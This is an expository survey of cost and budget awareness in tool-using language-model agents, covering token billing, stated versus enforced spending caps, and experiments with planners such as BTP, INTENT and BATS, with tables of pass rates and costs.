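# Cost and budget awareness in tool-using language-model agents

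## What it means for an agent to be aware of costs

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls an outside tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Almost every pass through the loop costs money. The company that hosts the model charges for the text the model reads and writes, many tools charge per request, and some agents place orders for goods. Cost awareness is an agent's ability to consider these costs when it chooses its next step.

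People care about cost awareness mostly because they leave agents unattended. Avilla writes in *Budgets* (2026), a guide for customers of the AI company Anthropic, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." A research agent can go on to read a hundred more web pages, and a coding agent can rerun an unreliable test all night. Unless something stops the agent, its owner learns of the expense when the bill arrives. Software may cut the agent off, or the agent may restrain itself, and much of the research depends on telling these two cases apart.

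### How an agent runs up a bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user wants a security review of a software project. The agent program combines the request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the outside packages the project relies on. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. Each pass through the loop is a turn. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no further tool calls.

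Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, wrote the cost of one request to a model as a sum of three parts:

cost = (reading price × tokens in the prompt) + (writing price × tokens in the answer) + fixed fee

Only some providers charge a fixed fee. Chen and his co-authors considered a small business that answers customers' questions with GPT-4, at $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. A typical question had a 1,800-token prompt and an 80-token answer. Reading the prompt cost 5.4 cents and writing the answer about half a cent, so reading made up more than 90% of the bill even though writing cost twice as much per token. At 360,000 questions a month, the total was roughly $21,200.

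An agent reads far more than that, because Codex sends the full history again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has read 55,000 tokens after ten turns and 210,000 after twenty, so a job twice as long involves nearly four times the reading. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can cache and reuse the earlier computation, and the work then grows in proportion to the length of the job. Small changes to the prompt can prevent this reuse. Bolin describes a bug that did so by listing the agent's tools in a varying order. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Bai and colleagues that a coding task done by an agent takes about a thousand times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

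Tools and machine time add their own charges. At the rates in Anthropic's developer documentation (*Session budgets*), a web search costs one cent and an hour of running time costs eight cents. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, report July 2026 prices from Google and Perplexity of $5 to $14 per thousand searches, with Perplexity also charging for tokens. These sums are small, but Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* that many tools give access to resources that stay scarce, such as live financial data and high-resolution satellite images, even as the price of generating text keeps falling. An agent that shops for its user also spends money on the goods.

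### Stating a limit and enforcing one

A budget is the most money, tokens, tool calls or turns an agent may use on a task. If the owner only writes the budget into the agent's instructions, it is a stated limit, and no software enforces it. The owner can also set an enforced cap, where software blocks further use or ends the run once the agent reaches the limit, whether or not the agent has been told about it.

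Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a stated limit that is "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The developer sets a number of tokens, and the model sees a countdown of how many remain, which it can use to pace its work and finish in good order. The model may still exceed the limit if stopping partway through an action would be worse than finishing it. The countdown is an example of budget feedback, a running report to the agent of what it has spent and what is left. The agent can use this feedback only if it arrives during the work. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also reports token use and cost in the message that closes a run, but by then only the owner can learn from it.

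An agent could pace itself perfectly by an accurate token countdown and still have a poor idea of what its owner pays. In a three-turn example from Anthropic, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens reviews some code. The program sends the model about 20,800 tokens in all, many of them repeated history, and the model writes 15,000. The countdown falls by only 19,000 because it counts each piece of text once, however often the program resends it.

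*Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that the platform enforces without relying on the model to track or limit its own spending. The platform prices everything the agent consumes and checks the total before each new request to the model. Once the total reaches the cap, the agent pauses, and it resumes if the owner raises or removes the cap. A request already under way runs to its end, so a session with a cap of 50 cents can stop at 53. If several strands of work run in parallel, each can overshoot by one request.

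An owner may state a limit, enforce one, do both or do neither, and an experiment that always does both cannot show which of them changed the agent's behavior. Nabi and colleagues varied the two independently in a randomized trial. Liu and colleagues put prices on calls to outside data services and compared agents that only received the prices and a running total with agents that software blocked from overspending. If software blocks all overspending, every run finishes within budget, so the perfect success rate is due to the software. A more informative measure is unenforced compliance, the share of runs that finish within budget when nothing would have stopped them from exceeding it.

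### Complying, adjusting and predicting

Compliance means finishing a task without spending more than the budget. It is the easiest ability to measure, but also the easiest to misread. As Wu and colleagues write, "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning." An agent that makes one cheap search and then answers, whatever the question, will comply with nearly any budget while ignoring it.

Budget responsiveness, also called conditioning, means that an agent changes what it buys, and how much, when prices or its budget change. An experimenter can detect it only by giving the agent the same task with different budgets or prices and comparing the purchases. Even then, a change in spending is weak evidence of good judgment, because an agent with more money may just buy more things it has no use for. A responsive agent with good judgment would buy an expensive report if a cheap search had failed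 and it had enough money, but not if the search had already produced the answer.

Predicting what a task will cost before starting it is a separate ability. An estimate would help the owner set a sensible budget, and the agent needs at least a rough one to decide whether to begin. Anthropic warns developers that a model given a plainly inadequate budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, may decline the task, shrink it drastically or stop early with a partial result. That is reasonable if the model has judged the job correctly, but a model that overestimates the cost turns down work it could have finished. Nabi and colleagues report evidence from Bai and colleagues that models tend to underestimate their own token use.

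An agent can be good at forecasting its costs but bad at staying within a budget, or the reverse. It may correctly predict an overrun and continue anyway. An agent that forecasts poorly can still stay within budget if it can see how much remains and stops when little is left.

### When another search is worth its price

Responsiveness needs a standard: what should an agent buy? The basic rule comes from decision theory. Pay for more information only if the expected gain exceeds the price. For an agent answering a question, write *V* for the value of a right answer, *p* for the chance of being right now, *q* for the chance of being right after one more search, and *c* for the price of the search. The search is worth buying when

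*V* × (*q* − *p*) > *c*

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a search raises the chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent expects to earn $0.60 without the search and $0.80 minus the search's price with it, so the search is worth $0.20. The agent should buy the search at $0.10, which leaves it $0.10 better off on average, but should answer without it at $0.30, when buying would leave it $0.10 worse off. If a search wouldn't make a correct answer more likely, the agent shouldn't pay anything for it.

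Cognitive scientists describe people in much the same way. Nabi and colleagues point to resource-rational analysis, which models a thinker with limited capacity as weighing the expected benefit of each computation against its cost. An agent can do the arithmetic easily, but it isn't given the 0.6 or the 0.8. It has to estimate how likely its present answer is to be right and how much a search would help, so an overconfident agent will stop too soon even if it handles prices flawlessly.

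A limited budget complicates the rule, because money spent now is money the agent cannot spend later. Suppose an agent has $0.10 left, searches cost $0.10 each, and it must answer two questions, each worth $1 if right. A search would raise its chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8 on the first question, a gain of $0.20, and from 0.3 to 0.8 on the second, a gain of $0.50. The agent should answer the first question without searching, even though the search would gain more than its price. Buying it would use up the money for the second search and forfeit a profit of $0.40, which brings the full cost of the first search to $0.50. Economists call the value of a small increase in a budget its shadow price. Whenever the shadow price is above zero, the full cost of an early purchase is higher than its listed price.

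Liu and colleagues give a more realistic example. A financial analyst has an agent gather evidence on hundreds of stocks each day, with a spending limit for each stock. Web searches are nearly free but unreliable, a database of official filings costs somewhat more, and one call to a premium data service can use up most of the budget. An agent that starts with the premium service, or keeps retrying a bad cheap search, may not have enough money left to finish the job, even though each step looked sensible. Liu and colleagues doubt that textbook methods of rationing by shadow price can solve this problem, because those methods add up the values of purchases as if they were independent, while much of a tool call's value lies in what it lets the agent do next.

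The rule also depends on whether unspent money affects the agent's score. Liu and colleagues score a run from 0 to 1 by the quality of its answer if the agent stayed within budget, and give it zero otherwise. Saving money doesn't raise the score, so the $0.30 search that was a bad buy above becomes a good one if the budget covers it and the agent has no better use for the money. Wu and colleagues define a payoff that falls with every unit the agent spends, even within budget, and treat going over as infinitely bad. An agent that does well under Liu's scoring by spending up to its limit may therefore be wasteful under Wu's.

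### Systems before 2025

Early designers of tool-using systems put limits in the surrounding software. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, the pattern many later agents follow. It allowed seven steps on questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages and five on fact-checking, because further steps had not helped. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text, and allowed one call per input so that the model could not go on calling tools forever. Its training data kept a call only if the result made the text that followed easier to predict by a set margin. This test measured the benefit of a call but not its cost, which the paper lists as a limitation. *FrugalGPT* (Chen and colleagues) sent each question to a cheap model first and moved on to a more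 expensive one only if a separate scoring program rated the answer too low. On a set of financial headlines, this cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was slightly more accurate. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent $4 for each software bug; if a run went over, the system submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

Benchmarks of the period usually reported cost after the run, as a statistic beside the success rate. Yang and colleagues reported an average of $1.59 per task for their agent with GPT-4 Turbo, but this average covered only solved tasks. Unsuccessful runs cost $2.52 on average, against a median of $1.21 for successful ones. They also found that 93% of solved tasks finished before exhausting the budget, compared with 69% of tasks overall, and suspected that a higher cap would add little. Nabi and colleagues object that such figures cannot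 establish the effect of a cap. A run that was never going to succeed and a run that the cap cut off just short of a fix both count as failures, and only an experiment that changes the cap can distinguish them.

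## Telling agents the price of each API call

The simplest way to make an agent spend less is to tell it what things cost. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this by putting a price on every call an agent made to an API, an interface through which one program requests data or services from another. Some agents had no price information, others saw the prices and a running total of their spending, and a third group used software that blocked any call they couldn't afford. Agents that saw the prices spent less than half as much on average as those that didn't, but they still went over budget on many tasks.

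### A market with made-up prices

The tasks derive from ToolBench, a collection for training and testing tool-using models. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) gathered 16,464 real APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and had ChatGPT write requests that would require them. One request is for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios, for a friend who is thinking of buying the stock.

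Tests that rely on live services are unstable because the services change or disappear. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *StableToolBench* that only 44.4% of calls to ToolBench's APIs still worked. They put a server in front of the services that returns a stored reply if it has one, otherwise tries the real API, and if that fails, has GPT-4 Turbo make up a plausible reply from the API's documentation. They also had three language models judge which of the 1,100 test tasks were solvable, and kept 765.

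Liu and colleagues used all 765 tasks. For each task, they retrieved 20 relevant tools, gave each one a random price between 5 and 50 units per call, and set the budget at 50. An agent could therefore afford one call to any tool, but calling two tools picked at random would exceed the budget about 60% of the time. They counted the agent's tokens separately and did not charge them to the budget.

Because the prices are random, an agent cannot have learned them in training. Expensive tools in this market are also no more reliable on average than cheap ones, so an agent loses nothing by always preferring the cheaper of two similar tools. Real buyers face a harder choice, because a premium data service may charge more for better data.

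### Spending with and without prices

The experiment used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it acts. The informed agents saw the budget in the request, a price in each tool's description, and the amounts spent and remaining after every call. No software stopped them from overspending, so the first row of the table measures how well they kept to the budget without enforcement.

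| | GPT-4.1 mini, no prices | GPT-4.1 mini, prices and totals | GPT-5 nano, no prices | GPT-5 nano, prices and totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within budget | 34.5% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Mean cost per task | 102.1 | 43.4 | 145.8 | 38.1 |
| Mean price per call | 28.2 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Tasks solved within budget | 19.1% | 30.9% | 18.1% | 48.5% |

GPT-5 nano spent more than GPT-4.1 mini when neither model was told the prices, but less when both were. Both models cut their spending mostly by making fewer calls. Dividing the mean cost by the mean price gives a rough count of calls per task, which fell from about 3.6 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from about 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano. Without prices, both models paid about 28 units per call, which is what an agent would pay if it chose tools at random. With prices, they switched to cheaper tools, but this had a smaller effect,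 especially for GPT-4.1 mini, which paid only 14% less per call.

For the pass rate in the last row, a language model judged whether each answer solved the task, and any run over budget counted as a failure. The rate can therefore rise because answers improve or simply because fewer runs go over budget. Among the runs that stayed within budget, the share that solved the task fell when the agents had prices, from about 55% to 46% for GPT-4.1 mini and from about 73% to 55% for GPT-5 nano. The drop is probably due to a harder mix of tasks among those runs rather than to worse work by the agents. An agent without prices stays within budget mostly on tasks that take one or two calls, which are likely to be the easy ones, while an agent with prices also limits its spending on harder tasks. Still, the rise in the pass rate is poor evidence that the agents were buying more wisely.

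The informed agents received the budget, the prices and the running total together, so the experiment also can't show which of these mattered. The prices alone might have been enough, or the agents might have ignored them and reacted only to the shrinking balance.

Two years earlier, the same kind of information had almost no effect. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Budget-Constrained Tool Learning with Planning*, gave ChatGPT tools priced from 1 to 10 and a budget of 20, then added the prices and the remaining budget to its instructions. When ChatGPT worked inside a search procedure that let it back up and try again after a failure, the share of tasks it solved within budget rose from 28.8% to 29.0%. Its mean cost fell from 78.3 to 73.3, still more than three times the budget. In a plain ReAct loop, the share rose from 34.1% to 36.5%, but the cost didn't fall. Newer models are probably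 better at acting on such information, but the setups also differ. The search procedure encourages new attempts, and the ReAct agent already spent only 15.4 units on average, which left it less to save.

### Where informed agents go wrong

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. When a tool returns an error or the wrong data, the agent calls it again or tries several similar tools, paying for each call. In StableToolBench, repeating an identical request usually returns the same useless answer because the server stores replies.

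The worked example fails in a more basic way. The agent has 50 units for the request about Google's accounts. It reminds itself of the limit and buys the cash flow statement for 38. After the program reports that 12 units remain, the agent says it will spend them on the balance sheet and calls a tool that costs 23. It ends 11 units over budget, with nothing left for the financial ratios, and notes the overrun in its answer. The agent had both the price and the balance but did not compare them, a check that an ordinary program performs without error. No retry or unlucky reply contributed to the overrun.

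Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models can also be too cautious, passing up calls that they need and could afford. The informed GPT-5 nano agent stayed within budget but failed to solve the task in about 39% of cases. Using a separate exhaustive search, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 82% of the tasks could be solved for 50 units, so at most 18% were out of reach. At least a fifth of all tasks were therefore solvable within budget, but the agent failed them without overspending. Excess caution may explain some of these failures, but others must come from buying the wrong tools, and the pass rate does not separate the two.

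Liu and colleagues also tested how agents respond to price changes. They varied the prices of the tools that ToolBench lists as intended for each task, from 50% below the original price to 50% above it, and left the prices of competing tools unchanged. The pass rates of agents that were told the prices varied strongly with these changes, although an agent that compares prices should switch to a substitute when its preferred tool becomes expensive. Some loss is unavoidable, since a price increase can make the only good tool unaffordable, but the same models did much better at the same prices when a planning program checked their purchases. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent given only a price list tends to stick with its initial approach and explore too few alternatives.

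GPT-5, a stronger model, showed a related weakness in *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's travel-planning tasks have no budget, but the agent must reach the goal as cheaply as possible. It can pay for each step separately or buy bundles that cover several steps, and a bundle may cost a little more or less than its parts. GPT-5 found the exact cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks, but in fewer than 75% of the hardest ones. When prices changed partway through a task without explicit notice, its score fell to about 35%. The scoring is strict, because a plan that costs even one unit too much counts as a failure. Even so, GPT-5 had a complete price list and needed only to add and compare prices, and it did this less reliably as the number of steps grew.

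### Refusing calls the agent can't afford

If an agent doesn't reliably compare a call's price with its balance, an enforced cap can keep it within budget. The enforcing methods that Liu and colleagues tried all did this on every task, by design, but they differed in how many tasks they solved and how much extra computation they needed.

One of them is DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree), the search procedure that Zheng and colleagues had used with ChatGPT. Qin and colleagues designed it because ReAct agents often follow one faulty call with another and never consider a different approach. DFSDT lets the agent abandon an approach, return to an earlier point and try a different action. It follows one branch to the end before starting another, since a single working solution is enough. Liu and colleagues added a rule that cuts off any branch whose next call would exceed the remaining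 budget. The weakness of this approach is that the agent pays for every call it makes while exploring, including those on branches it later abandons.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a different method, BTP, which sets a shopping list before the agent spends anything. It looks up how often each tool gave a helpful reply in the past, giving more weight to requests that resemble the present one, and uses the result as the tool's value *v*. Past use also gives a maximum number of calls for each tool. BTP then chooses the number of calls *f* to allow each tool, at price *c*, so as to

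maximize *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … while keeping *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + … within the budget

This is the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. Suppose the budget is 20. Tool A costs 8 and has a value of 0.6, tool B costs 5 and has a value of 0.5, and tool C costs 10 and has a value of 0.7. The agent may call A and B twice each and C once. The best list is two calls to B and one to C, which uses the whole budget and has a total value of 1.7. The agent then works as usual, but the program removes each tool once its quota has run out. It also bars any tool that has just returned an unhelpful reply.

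The plan takes little compute to make, but like rationing by shadow price, it adds up the values of calls as if they were independent. In the example, a second call to B counts for as much as the first. Once the agent has started, BTP never makes a new plan based on what the agent has found.

In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, BTP raised DFSDT's share of tasks solved within budget from 28.8% to 64.5% and cut its mean cost from 78.3 to 9.2. The savings are convincing, but the success rate is less so because it is based on ToolBench's original scoring. Guo and colleagues found that this scoring automatically passes an agent whenever the judging model labels the task unsolvable. In one of their trials of a depth-first search agent on 200 tasks, the judge counted only 17 answers as solutions, yet the pass rate was 50.5%. An agent that makes few API calls can do well under this rule. StableToolBench,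 which uses a fixed set of solvable tasks, is a harder test for BTP.

Liu and colleagues also included BATS, which a different team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), presented in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. BATS combines a running budget report with planning and self-checking, for agents that have a fixed number of calls to each tool rather than one sum of money.

### How INTENT checks a plan

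An agent that checks only whether it can afford the next call may buy something that leaves too little budget for the rest of the job, as happened with the 38-unit cash flow statement. Liu and colleagues designed a planner, INTENT, to catch such purchases by checking the whole plan first.

When the agent proposes a call, INTENT holds it back and simulates the rest of the task without spending any of the budget. A small language model, trained on about 28,000 records of successful calls, writes the reply the tool would give if the call achieved its purpose. The agent's own model reads the simulated reply and proposes the next call, and the process repeats until the agent is ready to answer. This produces a list of the calls the agent would make if every one succeeded.

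Real calls often fail, so adding up their prices would give too low a figure. A second small model estimates the chance *p* that each call will give the agent what it is after, and INTENT divides the call's price *c* by that chance. The reasoning is that an agent which repeats a call until it works, with the same chance each time, needs 1/*p* attempts on average: two if the chance is 0.5, four if it is 0.25. INTENT adds up the adjusted prices, multiplies the sum by a risk factor γ, and accepts the proposed call if

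γ × (*c*₁/*p*₁ + *c*₂/*p*₂ + …) ≤ remaining budget

and if the agent can also afford the next call at its actual price. Otherwise the call never runs. The agent instead receives the list of calls it was heading toward, with their prices and estimated chances, and has to think again.

An agent with 50 units might plan two calls, one priced at 12 units with a 0.6 chance of success and one at 15 units with a 0.75 chance. The adjusted prices are 12/0.6 = 20 and 15/0.75 = 20. They add up to 40, so INTENT accepts the first call at a risk factor of 1. If the second call had only a 0.4 chance, its adjusted price would be 37.5 and the sum 57.5, so INTENT would reject the plan at the same risk factor. A risk factor of 0.8 would reduce the sum to 46, and INTENT would accept the plan.

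Liu and colleagues set the risk factor at 0.5 throughout, so INTENT accepted plans with an expected cost of up to twice the money available. The agent still stays within budget at any risk factor, because INTENT checks the actual price of the next call. The rule of 1/*p* attempts also overestimates the cost for agents that would switch to another tool or give up after a failure or two. Raising the factor led agents to spend less and solve somewhat fewer tasks, and values between about 0.5 and 0.7 gave a good balance.

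On the request about Google, the agent again starts by proposing the 38-unit cash flow statement. INTENT estimates that the call has a 0.35 chance of success, which gives an adjusted price of about 109. The simulated plan continues with an income statement, which adds 11. Half of the total is about 60, so INTENT rejects the call. The agent then proposes a 7-unit call, but its estimated chance of success is only 0.02, which raises the adjusted price to 350, and INTENT rejects it too. INTENT accepts the third proposal, which costs 9 units. The agent then buys the income statement for 11 and the balance sheet for 23, spending 43 units in total.

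Liu and colleagues present this run as a success. The agent does succeed at budgeting, but its answer is partly wrong. To calculate the ratio of current assets to current liabilities, it estimates current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which has no basis in accounting. All the success rates in the experiment depend on a language model acting as judge, which could easily pass such an answer without checking it closely.

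INTENT has some shortcuts to save time. Once it has approved a plan, it allows the agent's next calls without a new simulation as long as they match that plan. It drops any tool with an estimated chance below 0.1 for the rest of the task. If the agent immediately repeats a call that INTENT has just rejected, INTENT assumes the call is necessary and allows it as long as the remaining budget covers it.

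### Tasks solved and tokens used

The next table gives each method's pass rates and token use, with the uninformed agent's token use set to 1. The token figures include tokens used by the planners.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Tokens | GPT-5 nano: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and totals, no blocking | 30.9% | 0.56 | 48.5% | 0.76 |
| DFSDT | 44.9% | 1.14 | 57.2% | 1.08 |
| BTP | 46.4% | 0.84 | 57.7% | 0.87 |
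| BATS | 53.0% | 4.13 | 52.8% | 5.76 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 1.70 | 76.0% | 2.40 |

INTENT solved the most tasks with both models. With GPT-5 nano, it came close to the 82% of tasks that Liu and colleagues believe can be solved within the budget. BATS used far more tokens and, with GPT-5 nano, solved fewer tasks than BTP. However, Liu and colleagues had to adapt BATS from separate call limits to a single budget, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

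Methods that enforce the budget score higher than the informed agent partly because a blocked agent can't fail a task by overspending. With GPT-5 nano, this explains only some of INTENT's lead. The informed agent exceeded the budget on 12.4% of tasks. If blocking had turned all of those into successes, its pass rate would have risen from 48.5% to 60.9%. INTENT reached 76.0%, so it succeeded on at least 15% of tasks where the informed agent stayed within budget but failed. INTENT's planner therefore led the agent to make better purchases, in addition to blocking those it couldn't afford.

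It is harder to say which part of INTENT produces the improvement. Liu and colleagues removed its components one at a time, using GPT-4.1 mini. When INTENT checked only the adjusted price of the next call and did not simulate later ones, the pass rate was 60.2%. When it ran the simulation but treated every call as certain to succeed, the pass rate was 59.3%. Both figures are close to the full planner's 63.8% and almost double the informed agent's 30.9%. Either component may partly make up for the loss of the other. But much of the benefit could also come from a simpler feature that both reduced versions share, which is that software refuses a bad call at no charge, explains why, and lets the agent try something else. The main comparison cannot settle this because it does not include an ordinary informed agent with a plain block on unaffordable calls.

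INTENT also uses information that the informed agent lacks. The price list shows that a cash flow tool costs 7 units, but not that it almost never works. INTENT's predictor learned from about 86,000 past calls which tools tend to fail. Replacing the predictor with just each tool's historical success rate gave a pass rate of 62.7%, only a point lower, and a gap that small could be chance with 765 tasks. Listing past success rates beside the prices might therefore give the informed agent some of the same benefit, though Liu and colleagues did not report testing this.

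The experiment's budget leaves out the cost of the tokens used for planning. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the informed agent, because the agent's own model has to process calls that may never happen. The extra tokens are well worth their cost if they prevent a wasted call to an expensive financial database. For web searches at a cent each, planning could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

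### Why not train the agent instead?

Liu and colleagues prefer a separate planner to training the agent itself to budget, mainly because tool markets keep changing. As new services appear and prices change, what a model learned about tools in training goes out of date, and it may keep favoring the tools it was trained on. Updating a very large model each time would be expensive. INTENT's helper models are small enough to train on a single graphics card, and the planner already performed well with a few thousand records of past calls. An owner can also attach the planner to a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

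This is a good argument against teaching a model particular tools and prices. It is weaker against teaching a general habit of pacing, which doesn't go out of date when a price changes. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that this kind of training can work and generalizes to budgets not seen in training.

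## Search agents given a fixed number of calls

An owner can also limit an agent's calls without pricing each one, for example by allowing a research agent 100 web searches per question. In their work on BATS, Liu and colleagues found that giving an agent a larger allowance hardly increases how much it searches, but that it answers more questions correctly if it can see how much of the allowance is left. Software ended every run at the cap, so the study measures how well agents use an allowance, not whether they would keep to one that wasn't enforced.

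### Searching the same amount with a larger allowance

The agents follow the ReAct pattern and have two tools. One searches the web and returns titles and short excerpts, and the other fetches the full text of a page. Each tool has its own limit on calls. The main test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

With a cap of 30 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran an average of 13.77 searches per question and answered 10.5% of the questions correctly. With a cap of 100, it ran 14.24 searches and answered 12.6% correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a rigid strategy, in which the agent stops once it has a plausible answer or concludes that it is stuck, however many calls remain.

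The plain agent received no reports on its budget, however, so a higher cap could only affect runs that would have reached the lower one. About 9% of runs reached 30 searches and none reached 100. The agent stopped on its own well short of its allowance, after a number of searches that differs from model to model. Under the same cap of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran about 30 searches per question, twice as many as Pro, and answered only 10.0% correctly.

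### What the agent sees

The budget tracker is text that a program inserts into the agent's prompt, so it requires no retraining. At the start, the agent reads that it has separate budgets for search queries and web pages, and that it must adapt its strategy to what remains. The instructions include this advice:

| Budget left | Searches per round | Pages per round | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | up to 2 or 3 | explore broadly |
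| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 refined queries | 1 or 2 | fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 | check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page in total, if essential | | answer, or admit there is no answer |

After every tool result, the program adds the number of queries and pages used and the number remaining.

With a cap of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three question sets. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions about the Chinese web, and HLE-Search has 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require searching. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers without the tracker and then with it, averaged over three runs.

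| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. Still, all nine comparisons showed a gain, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The cause is less certain, because the tracker combines a count of remaining calls with advice on how to search, and no agent in the study received only one of the two. Nabi and colleagues later ran a controlled test with coding agents and found that telling them the cap helped no more than a placebo sentence.

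### Spending better or spending more

To compare agents that use different mixtures of text and tools, Liu and colleagues add everything up in money:

cost = token charges + (searches × price per search) + (pages × price per page)

Tokens are priced at the provider's rates, including the discount for cached text, and each call to either tool is priced at a tenth of a cent. Under the cap of 100, the plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent made an average of 15.6 calls per question across both tools, which cost about 1.6 cents. The total cost per question was 9.9 cents, so tokens made up 84% of it even though the budget limited only calls.

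Liu and colleagues argue that the tracker's benefit comes "not from spending more, but from spending differently." Their main evidence is the comparison below, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column is the mean cost divided by the share of correct answers.

| Agent | Cap per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages | Cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
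| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With a cap of 10, the agent with the tracker was as accurate as the plain agent with a cap of 100, and it ran 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. But compared with the plain agent under the same cap, it ran 8% more searches, read 82% more pages and cost 31% more, and its cost per correct answer was no lower.

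The tracker was also a cheaper way to improve accuracy than a higher cap. It added 1.6 cents per question and raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 64 cents for each additional correct answer. Raising the plain agent's cap from 10 to 100 added 4.7 cents per question and raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or about $2 for each additional correct answer.

The agent with the tracker also divided its calls differently. With a cap of 10, it read 12.9 pages for every 100 searches, while the plain agent read 7.6. Liu and colleagues report a smaller difference because they compare it with the plain agent under a cap of 100, which read 9.6. Reading more pages per search probably helps, since full pages contain details that search excerpts leave out. They also print transcripts in which the agent with the tracker searches broadly when it has many calls left and writes precise queries when it has few.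 These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

The best evidence that the tracker helps an agent use its calls better comes from a coding test. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 50 tool calls each. The plain agent fixed 36.8% of them and the agent with the tracker fixed 55.4%. Both used about 46 calls per problem, at nearly the same cost. With an average so close to the cap, many runs must have ended at or near it, so the tracker probably helped the agent finish its fix before it ran out of calls. With a cap of 70, the gap narrowed from 18.6 percentage points to 7.

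Results from τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of a shop, are harder to explain by pacing. The plain Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 59.0% of tasks with an average of 6.59 calls, whether the cap was 30 or 50, so it seems to have had no need to ration calls under either cap. With the tracker and a cap of 50, it completed 63.2%. The tracker's instructions may have made it more thorough, or the difference may be chance, as there were only 114 tasks.

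### Pursuing a lead or starting afresh

An agent that is told how many calls it has left can still waste them on a bad lead. Two of the researchers, Wang and Liu, told VentureBeat that an agent without budget awareness may use 10 or 20 calls on a loosely related lead before reaching a dead end. BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling) adds planning and verification to the budget tracker to prevent this.

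When planning, the agent sorts the clues in a question into exploration clues, which are broad enough to produce a list of candidates, and verification clues, which are narrow and used to check those candidates. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port town in the 1930s, trained as a pharmacist and dedicated her second book to a lighthouse keeper. Her birthplace and profession are exploration clues, and the dedication is a verification clue. The agent starts with the broad clues because searching for the dedication first might lead straight to the answer, but could also use up the budget and find nothing. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, each marked as pending, done, failed or partly done, with the number of calls spent on it. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

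Verification begins when the agent proposes an answer. The model goes through the question's clues one at a time and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then makes one of three decisions:

- **Success:** the answer satisfies every clue. BATS stores it and, if calls remain, starts a new attempt.
- **Continue:** a few clues remain unverified, but the approach is sound and there is enough budget to correct it.
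- **Pivot:** the approach has a basic flaw, its searches keep failing, or too little budget remains to repair it. The agent abandons the approach and tries another.

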